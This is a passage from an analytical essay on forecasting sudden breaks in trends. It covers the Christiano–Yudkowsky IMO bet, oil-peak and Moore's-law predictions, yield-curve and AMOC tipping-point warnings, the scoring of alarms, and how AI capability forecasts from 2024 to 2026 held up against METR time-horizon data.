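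Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that base rates for technology in general stop being relevant once you know what kind of technology you have. Most shops don't sell books, but that doesn't matter to a customer already in a bookshop. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans, so he would judge what an AI with similar abilities could do by studying those abilities, not the histories of the steam engine and the telescope. Yudkowsky likewise grouped AI with natural selection and human beings, though he conceded that these cases are too few and too different to give a proper base rate.

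Bensinger is right that when the mechanism is known, as it was for anyone who could calculate the speed of an ocean-crossing missile, there is no need to ask what share of technologies jump. But this argument depends on direct evidence, and the disagreement is over whether there is comparable evidence for AI. Shah accepted that something like a new physical principle would change his estimate. He doubted that AI involves one, and doubted it more if powerful AI arrives soon, since it would then probably resemble today's systems.

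The human example can also support either side. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took part, summarised the two readings. The first is that evolution found the core of general reasoning by chance, and AI developers may do the same. The second is that human brains became just good enough to accumulate culture, which then made spaceships possible. If the second reading is right, AI might not produce such a sudden change, because it arrives in a world that already has culture.

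Bayes' rule shows how much a fact about the mechanism could change Shah's 5% probability of a jump. Suppose half of the technologies that jump depend on some threshold, and only one in 20 of the others does. Learning that AI depends on such a threshold would then raise the probability to about 34%. Raising it from 5% to 90% would take evidence that is about 170 times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not. Shah and Bensinger could agree on this arithmetic and still reach very different probabilities, because they disagree about what people have learned about AI so far.

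Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought that history could still help even if intelligence has little in common with bridges. We can learn from it how rarely people make great leaps of insight, and whether they tend to exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones. Bensinger thought that even rough reasoning about the mechanism would outweigh both kinds of evidence. That seems too strong for AI, because AI research still depends largely on people, so researchers' past record of great insights is still relevant. That record will become less relevant as AI systems take over their work.

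### Whether a smooth measure can always be found

Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth graphs prove much. He argued that somebody can always draw a straight line through an event after it happens, because by then they know which graph to draw.

Ship sizes support his point. When AI Impacts' researchers assumed linear or exponential growth, they found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships. When they used a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards a fixed date, all eleven disappeared, and the Great Eastern's lead over the trend shrank from about 400 years to between 11 and 13. But the hyperbola would have predicted later ship sizes very badly. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, yet about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

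People can just as easily find jumps afterwards by choosing what to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, this was a jump of two thousand years' worth of progress, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. AI Impacts chose its measures with particular inventions in mind, so it had some freedom to do this. Nagy and colleagues had less, because they measured every technology by the cost of one unit.

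The remedy is to name the measure before the result is known. Christiano offered to do so for AI revenue, benchmark scores and the work that AI does. He argued that if breaks were as common as Yudkowsky thought, Yudkowsky should be able to predict some of these better than he could. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't care about such measures. He said no one had been able to tell from the falling error in predicting text which new skills GPT-3 would have, and he expected smooth trends of that sort to continue even as the world ended. His answer is consistent, but it makes his view hard to test. It also changes the complaint to one that trends may be real and known in advance, yet have no known connection to the events that matter.

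### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students get six very hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

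Christiano raised his initial guesses after looking through past contests and noticing how often four solved problems had been enough for gold. Neither man was extrapolating a curve. The forecasting site Metaculus also had a similar question at about 8%.

Christiano then wrote down how he would change his forecasts if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of AI that transforms the economy by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very abruptly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. These figures imply that he considered gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as it was otherwise. Given his overall 8% probability of gold, that means roughly 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it was not.

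He also said the bet would barely test extrapolation, because he had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would not test his claim about crowded fields either, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low. It would mostly test his intuition about a subject he had never worked in.

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The contest's coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the model or how the company had run it. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, whose answers former medallists had graded. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the result did not fulfil Christiano's separate 4% forecast. He conceded the main question,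 and a prediction market on it resolved to yes.

The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. By 2025 the method had changed a great deal, but the number of problems solved had risen only from four to five. That was enough for gold, so the progress looks more like a jump when measured in medals than in problems solved. The 2025 exam was also fairly easy, since more students than usual solved the third problem.

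Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the bet. Both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, but he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Had no AI won gold, the same rule would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Several readers objected at the time that even a factor of two was too much for a question each man had thought about for a few hours, and Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable.

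Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets. Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano pointed out that he could hardly collect on that bet until just before the end. They found no other clean disagreement that would be settled before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

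## The record of theories that predict a break

Trend-first forecasters have a practical reply to the turkey argument. Predicting a break means saying which break will come and when, and the people who try are often wrong. A turkey that expected to die every morning would have been wrong for 1,000 days before it was right on day 1,001.

Theories have sometimes predicted a break years in advance. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists discovered fission. But people remember successful predictions better than failed ones, so a fair comparison has to include both.

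### Scoring a predicted break

A forecaster who predicts a break has to name in advance a measurable event and the period in which it will happen. Without a deadline, a predicted recession always comes eventually. The prediction is a *hit* if the break comes in that period and a *false alarm* if it doesn't. A break that comes without a prediction is a *miss*. Giving no warning when no break comes also counts in the forecaster's favour. A prediction may be right about the event and wrong about the date, so the score should also record the timing error in years.

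The hit rate is the share of breaks that had a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that had one. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a warning multiplies the odds of a break.

The recession forecasts that An and colleagues collected predicted 5 of 153 recessions (3%) by April of the year before, with false alarms in 8 of the 1,153 cases without a recession (0.7%). An alarm therefore multiplied the odds of a recession by almost five. Of the 13 alarms, 5 were right (38%), compared with the 12% expected by chance. By April of the recession year itself, an alarm multiplied the odds by about 23.

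A trend line never predicts a break, so it scores zero on both rates.

### The peak in American oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production had been rising for most of a century, so extending the trend would not have predicted a peak. Hubbert started from the total oil that the country could ever recover. If production rises and falls roughly symmetrically, it peaks when half of that oil is gone. By 1956 the country had pumped a little over 50 billion barrels and was pumping about 2.5 billion a year. With a total of 150 billion, the halfway mark of 75 billion was about ten years away. A total of 200 billion, which Hubbert thought optimistic, delayed the peak by only five years.

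Production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Hubbert's prediction was a hit, with the right year on his higher estimate of recoverable oil and a five-year error on his lower one. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made shale oil profitable to extract, and by 2018 production had passed the 1970 record. Hubbert's theory did not predict this second break because it treated the recoverable total as fixed. A trend line through the years of decline would have missed it too.

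Hubbert also expected world production to peak around 2000, at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual production that year was about twice as high and still growing. In 1919 David White, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, thought American production might peak within three years, but by 1970 the country was producing about nine times as much as in 1919. Oil production must surely peak eventually, since the supply is finite, but several predictions of the date were wrong and one famous one was right.

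### The end of Moore's law

Gordon Moore made one of the best predictions about Moore's law. He predicted from the causes of the trend that it would slow, and he got the size and date of the change roughly right. In 1965 he had observed that the number of components on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he broke this growth down into the contributions of larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. Little wasted space remained, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by around 1980. It did, somewhat sooner than he expected.

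Predictions that the law would end have done much worse. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead at Caltech calculated that transistors would stop working properly below a length of about a quarter of a micrometre. Many engineers at the time expected an even earlier limit, but the industry passed a quarter of a micrometre by the end of the 1990s. Such calculations usually applied to a particular transistor design, and engineers responded by changing the materials, voltage or shape.

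It is also unclear what would count as the end of Moore's law. Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, because shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use in proportion, but the number of transistors kept growing. In 2015 Intel said that its doubling time had stretched to about two and a half years. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, referring to performance at a given price, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, insisted that it was alive, referring to the number of transistors.

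If we accept that the law ended in 2015, someone who had predicted every year since 1976 that it would end within twelve months would have been right once, after 39 false alarms. That one correct prediction deserves no special credit.

### The inverted yield curve

Ten-year US government bonds normally pay a higher interest rate than three-month ones. When they pay less, the *yield curve* is inverted. An inversion often precedes a recession. One theory is that investors expect a weak economy and expect the central bank to respond by cutting short-term rates, so they accept a lower rate now to secure it for ten years.

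The yield curve inverted before all eight American recessions between 1969 and 2020. It also inverted in 1966, when growth slowed without a recession. The time from inversion to recession varied from about five months to almost a year and a half. The economist Campbell Harvey described the relation in his 1986 dissertation, so only the last four recessions tested it on new data. Its success in 2020 was partly luck, since a pandemic caused that recession and bond investors can hardly have foreseen it in 2019.

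In October 2022 the curve inverted again, and it stayed inverted for most of the next two years. That same month, Bloomberg's economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%. In May 2023 a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model based on the gap between the two rates gave a chance of about 70% that the economy would be in recession a year later. But the economy grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024, and no recession began. The curve may have inverted for a different reason this time, because investors expected the central bank to cut rates as inflation fell. Harvey himself had warned in early 2023 that the inversion might be a false alarm.

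From 1986 to 2024 the theory therefore had four hits, no misses and one false alarm. American recessions have begun about every six or seven years since 1945, so an alarm raised at random with an 18-month deadline would be right a little over a fifth of the time. The curve did much better than that, even counting the recent false alarm and leaving out the lucky hit of 2020, though five alarms are a small sample.

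### Why a system slows down before it tips

Hubbert and Harvey each studied one system. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that many systems, from lakes to financial markets, might show the same warning signs before an abrupt change. If so, a forecaster could predict a break without knowing much about its causes.

Imagine a ball in a bowl. If someone nudges it, it rolls back to the bottom. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly, and small nudges carry it further. Eventually the bowl has no rim on one side, and the ball rolls away. In a real system, the nudges are random disturbances such as weather, and the ball's position is a quantity such as the strength of an ocean current. Near its resting point, the system roughly follows

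dx = −α·x·dt + σ·dB

where x is the distance from the resting point, α is how quickly the system recovers, and σ·dB stands for the random disturbances. The variance of x is σ²/2α, and the correlation between two readings a time Δt apart is e^(−α·Δt). Both rise as α falls.

If the recovery rate α falls from 1 to 0.25 a year, the time it takes for half of a disturbance to fade rises from about eight months to almost three years. The variance quadruples, and the correlation between readings a year apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78. This slowing recovery is called *critical slowing down*, and rising variance and correlation are its usual signs.

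Most of the warning comes late. In the standard model of a tipping point, a saddle-node bifurcation, the recovery rate α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the critical value. Halfway there, α has fallen by only 29% and the variance has risen by 41%. α falls to a quarter of its initial value only after the system has covered about 94% of the distance. Long records help, but they may have to be very long. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that the signals in a climate model gave up to 250 years of warning, after about 550 years of monitoring.

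The signs are also less universal than researchers first hoped. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple model ecosystems that collapse without the usual signals. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet contain partly collapsed states as well as a full collapse, and that slowing down alone does not show which is coming.

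### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test warning signs on past collapses. For example, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for them before abrupt climate changes in the Earth's distant past. Choosing cases because a collapse happened can make a useless signal look good.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed this with simulated animal populations that recovered from small losses but died out if they fell below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no population was drifting towards a tipping point, but 266 still collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and correlation rose more often than they did in the simulations as a whole. A researcher with only these 266 records might have concluded that the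 signals worked.

The signals appeared because a population that collapses by chance has to have a run of bad luck first. Several losses in a row take it far from its usual size, which raises both the variance and the correlation between successive readings. Although these populations did collapse, most populations in the same position at the moment of the warning would have recovered, because conditions still pulled them back. A different test fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the data and found no such approach in any of the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings caution that this result doesn't make model-based tests immune to the problem, and they recommend experiments that follow many copies of a system, including those that never tip.

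Judging theories by their famous predictions is a mistake, because predictions often become famous for coming true. Hubbert's reputation rests on his forecast that US oil production would peak around 1970, and some investors became famous for predicting the 2008 crash. To learn whether their methods work, we would also need the predictions of people who used similar methods in years when no break occurred.

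### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps the water sink by making it denser. If melting ice dilutes the water, less of it sinks, so the current weakens and brings less salt, which makes the water even less dense. This feedback could in principle shut the current down.

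In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when this system of ocean currents (the AMOC) would collapse. Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of this series had risen above their normal range by about 1970. They assumed that the AMOC was approaching a saddle-node bifurcation and that an unknown controlling factor was moving towards its critical value at a constant rate. With one method, they estimated that this movement began in 1924 and would take 133 years, which puts the collapse in 2057. A second method gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

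The forecast therefore depends on both a theory of the break and a trend extrapolation. The theory describes what happens near the critical value, but the date comes from extending a straight line in a quantity nobody has measured directly. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average from their data once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288. They thought subtracting it twice was better because the result matched other measurements of the current.

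*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on an invented system that cannot tip, but whose random disturbances become more persistent over time. The method predicted a tipping date in every run, because it assumes that a tipping point is coming and estimates only when. It did better than two alternatives when the data met all its assumptions, but small departures from those assumptions shifted the predicted dates considerably.

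Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to other records of the real ocean. Using one alternative temperature dataset moved the predicted date past the year 3000, and combining it with a different measure of the current moved the date past 4700. With these uncertainties included, the range ran from 2050 to infinity. Part of the rise in variance in the original dataset came from the way its compilers had filled gaps in the early records. The assumption of constant movement is also doubtful, because the warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly in a straight line since 1850 but will continue to do so only in an extreme emissions scenario.

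The criticism is mostly about the date. Ben-Yami and colleagues think the evidence that the current has become less stable holds despite these uncertainties, because trends in correlation depend less on the dataset than trends in variance do. Other researchers are less confident. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken, but also that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of the risk of false alarms.

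A theory with more physics may predict better. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic current in a detailed climate model and found that the flow of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern edge reached a minimum before the collapse. They conclude that the real current is on its way to tipping. When they applied the usual statistical signals to the same simulation, the results depended on which years they analysed.

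Nobody can yet say whether the forecast of an AMOC collapse is correct. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025), direct measurements show a weakening of 0.9 ± 0.7 million cubic metres a second per decade, and scientists need to keep measuring until at least 2034 to tell whether this is natural variation. Detecting even a change in trend would then take decades. Lohmann calls climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, meaning that forecasters have no earlier cases of the same kind to check their method against. He concludes that such predictions first need a very strong theoretical basis.

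A steep decline would not settle the matter either. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) describes a study projecting that the current will weaken by 51%, give or take 8 points, by 2100 if emissions stay roughly on today's path. Some journalists misread this as a 50% chance of collapse. In some climate models, the current declines steadily as the planet warms until it shuts down, without passing any tipping point. A forecaster could then predict the shutdown by extending the decline, even though the theory attributes it to a break.

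### Experts with one big theory

In the largest study of expert predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels to distinguish *hedgehogs*, who explain events with one big theory, from *foxes*, who draw on many partial explanations and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-term questions within their own field, where they knew enough to find support for their theory in almost anything and became too confident.

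The experts as a group were overconfident as well. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. They did not clearly beat simple extrapolation in any field.

This is strong evidence against trusting a confident theorist over a trend line on ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence about rare breaks, because Tetlock's scores average over thousands of forecasts, so correctly predicting one great upheaval would barely raise a forecaster's score. Defenders of hedgehogs also argue that some exaggeration is forgivable because missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. But someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 5% can say so and add that this is high enough to justify precautions. If they say 80%, their listeners can't tell a serious warning from a routine one.

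### What an unreliable alarm is worth

Suppose a break happens in 2% of years, and a theory predicts half of the breaks but also wrongly predicts one in 5% of quiet years. A thousand years would include 20 breaks and 980 quiet years.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Quiet year | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 59 alarms are right, or about one in six. The theory gives false alarms in only 5% of quiet years, but quiet years are so common that they produce most of the alarms. Inferring from the low false-alarm rate that an alarm is probably right is an error lawyers call the *prosecutor's fallacy*. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the example of a thief with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million people, 200 of whom fit that description. A man who fits it is one of 200 possible thieves,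 so without other evidence the chance that he is guilty is about 0.5%.

Yet the alarm is informative. It raises the odds of a break tenfold, from 20:980 (1:49) to 10:49, and the probability from 2% to 17%. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1.1%.

A forecaster who never predicts a break is right in 98% of years, while the theory is right in only 94%. Counting correct years therefore favours the forecaster, even though he never warns of a break. *Rock is Strong*, a response to an essay by Scott Alexander, discusses a security guard in a shop that burglars almost never enter. Every noise he investigates turns out to be the wind, so he could stop checking and almost always be right, but then the shop would have no reason to employ him.

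The value of the alarms depends on what people can do in response. Suppose a break causes a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 5 prevents the whole loss if people take it that year. Over a thousand years, people who never take it lose 2,000. If they take it every year, they spend 5,000. If they take it only after an alarm, they spend 295 on precautions and lose 1,000 to the ten breaks that came without an alarm. Their total is 1,295, about a third less than if they had never taken the precaution, even though the theory is wrong five times out of six.

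A theory can be worth listening to without a good record, because a trend line by construction catches no breaks and even a poor theory can add something to it. But the theory's alarms have to come more often before breaks than at other times. Someone who predicts a crash every year has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so their alarm leaves the probability of a crash at 2%. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 20% instead of 5%, an alarm would raise the probability only to about 5%.

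These rates have to be estimated from the historical record, which is short for rare breaks. The base rate may also be lower than a theory's supporters assume. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which abrupt responses to small changes in conditions were rarely detectable. If breaks happened in 0.2% of years instead of 2%, the same theory would be right in only about one alarm in fifty.

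Theories can support one another if they are independent. A second, independent alarm with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 17% to 67%. But theories often share data or assumptions, and then the second alarm adds much less. For example, if two economists both base their warnings on the yield curve, the two warnings count as one.

### When failed warnings should count

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander applies the reasoning from his example of the doctor's warnings to fears that Russia might use nuclear weapons if the West sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack and another gives it no chance. If someone considers the theories equally likely, three new weapons without an attack should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to 48.5%. People who say the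 warnings have been proved wrong are treating a 2% chance as a confident prediction.

The table shows how many failed warnings it takes to lower a theory's probability from 50% to below 10%, if the rival theory predicts that the event won't happen.

| Stated chance each time | Failed warnings needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 109 |
| 10% | 21 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

A failed forecast should therefore count against the model or method behind it in proportion to how confident the forecast was. The New York Fed model's 70% was a serious miss, but it didn't refute the model. Bloomberg's 100% was wrong, though the method behind it could still be useful.

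Alexander also asks whether the risk grows over time. The risk of death rises with age, so if a pundit wrongly predicts every year that an elderly dictator will die, people should ignore the pundit and go back to the actuarial table. The failed predictions don't show that the dictator will never die. By contrast, the risk that the winning party will abolish democracy doesn't rise with each election. If someone puts that risk at 90% every time, a listener who thinks it almost impossible but trusts that person as much as himself should start at 45% and be down to 0.09% after three uneventful elections.

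Alexander puts AI in the first group because he thinks that sufficiently advanced AI is bound to become dangerous. He mentions critics who say that safety advocates feared models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and were wrong each time. If the advocates only meant that each new size deserved a check, he is right that harmless models don't discredit them. But his argument assumes that the risk rises, which is part of what the critics dispute. That assumption comes from the theory under dispute, without anything like the millions of deaths that support the actuarial table.

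Repeated failure should also count against the theory, not just its dates, when each date rested on a reason that turned out to be false. Transistors shrank past a limit that physicists had calculated, so the calculation was wrong or incomplete, and the next one based on the same assumptions deserved less trust. Repeated failure should count against the theory too when forecasters move the date each time without becoming less confident, or when warnings come no more often before breaks than at other times, even if each warning was modest.

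Some people warn of a break without giving a probability or a date. Under these rules, a failed warning doesn't count against them, but a successful one shouldn't count in their favor either. For example, someone who says only that AI progress may stall or take off at any moment will be right whatever happens.

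## How forecasts of AI fared from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, some forecasters predicted that AI progress would continue on its existing trend, some that it would level off, and some that it would speed up. They attached dates to their predictions, which can therefore be checked against later measurements. Most used METR's time horizon, so all three kinds of forecast can be compared with the same data, at least until the spring of 2026, when the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

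### The change of slope

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they warned that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". When METR refitted the trend with its enlarged task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but for models released since 2024 it was 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

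The table extends three growth rates from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes on the enlarged suite in April 2025. It compares the projected horizons with METR's later measurements, all in hours.

| Model | Doubling every 207 days | Every four months | Every 89 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 | 11 | 20 | about 12 |
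| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 7 | 16 | 35 | at least 16 |

The old rate was about a fifth too low in November and less than half the measured value by February. The four-month rate was a third too high in November but close in February. The 89-day rate was far too high both times, so a forecaster who switched to METR's newest estimate would have overshot. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, this lowered Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The values for o3 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction.)

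The November result alone could not show which rate was right, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours, which includes all three forecasts.

Part of the change in slope came from METR enlarging its task suite. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the enlarged one. The enlarged suite lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

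Another part may come from using human time as the measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so its successors still had most of this easier range to cover.

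But growth stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling about every 97 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of the uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

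Epoch AI's index shows a similar change. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the best models. The best fit put the break between the lines in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Epoch AI also finds growth about 90% faster after that month on its published index, the ECI. These findings give METR's result some support, but not independent support, because both measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on coding and similar skills.

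### The part played by reasoning models

The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Every model that set a new high score in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The pattern across skills also fits the idea that reasoning models contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This suits the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models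 appeared.

The timing fits less well, because the estimated break came five months before o1-preview. But fitting two joined lines can place a break too early. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting lines bend before the jump. Reasoning models are therefore a plausible main cause, but the timing does not rule out other causes.

Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster extrapolating the trend would have predicted at the start of September 2024, just before o1-preview was released. They chose this date as about the worst possible for extrapolation. The extrapolated trend slightly underestimated the next year of progress.

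A small error on this scale can mean a large error in time horizon. If the forecaster had used the slope from before the break, the forecast would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year. That is roughly a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and only half a year of progress at the new rate. But under Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, a model 0.34 units more capable has a time horizon about 3.5 times as long.

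The new models were also not a large jump in capability over earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini, released with o1-preview, scored 2.16. That difference is about one year of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. In METR's series, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 5.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 had roughly double that. With the horizon doubling every four months, that is four months of progress.

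Refitting the trend found the change of slope, but late. METR raised the possibility 11 months after the estimated break. Ho and colleagues published their fit in December 2025 and METR published its own in January 2026, about 20 months after the break. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their test detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. On the real data, the speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under the test's twofold threshold, so a forecaster who applied the threshold strictly would have reported no change.

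### The plateau forecast

Less than two weeks after METR's refit, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the time-horizon data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), they fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models:

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, σ is the logistic function, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. The estimated inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, is 6 June 2025. σ equals one half at that point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon in June was therefore about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

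In December 2025 METR had already listed Claude Opus 4.5 above this ceiling, at 289 minutes on the original tasks. Ge and colleagues' data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released a few days before Opus 4.5 came out. The Opus 4.5 estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve, because its confidence interval went down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, almost five times the ceiling.

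METR measured these last two models on the enlarged task suite, so the comparison is not exact. But among the models METR measured on both suites, the change raised no horizon by more than 55%, which is too little to explain a threefold difference.

#### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, Ge and colleagues measured error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

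Measuring errors in minutes gives recent models almost all the weight. On the original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. A curve that put GPT-4 at zero would be penalized about as much as one that put GPT-5 at 143 minutes. A good fit is therefore little evidence that the curve describes the years when horizons grew from seconds to minutes. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given percentage counts equally for every model, so several years of steady doubling carry more weight and a recent slowdown takes longer to show up.

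METR gives another reason to distrust S-curves fitted at this stage. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, adding Opus 4.5 to the 15 models could have raised the estimated ceiling considerably.

#### A plateau with two parts

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a clearer causal story:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

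The base term represents what a model can do without explicit reasoning, and the reasoning term represents what training for reasoning adds. Each term follows its own S-curve, and because the two are multiplied, total growth can keep looking exponential after the first technology levels off, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. The researchers proved that a product of such curves grows quickly until the last one passes its inflection point, then levels off. Using METR's data, they put the base term's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning term's in June 2026.

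This version is harder to grade because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and most of the measurements in METR's series came too early to distinguish the two. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were above both curves. In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That counts against a plateau in the second half of 2026, though METR had added new tasks by then.

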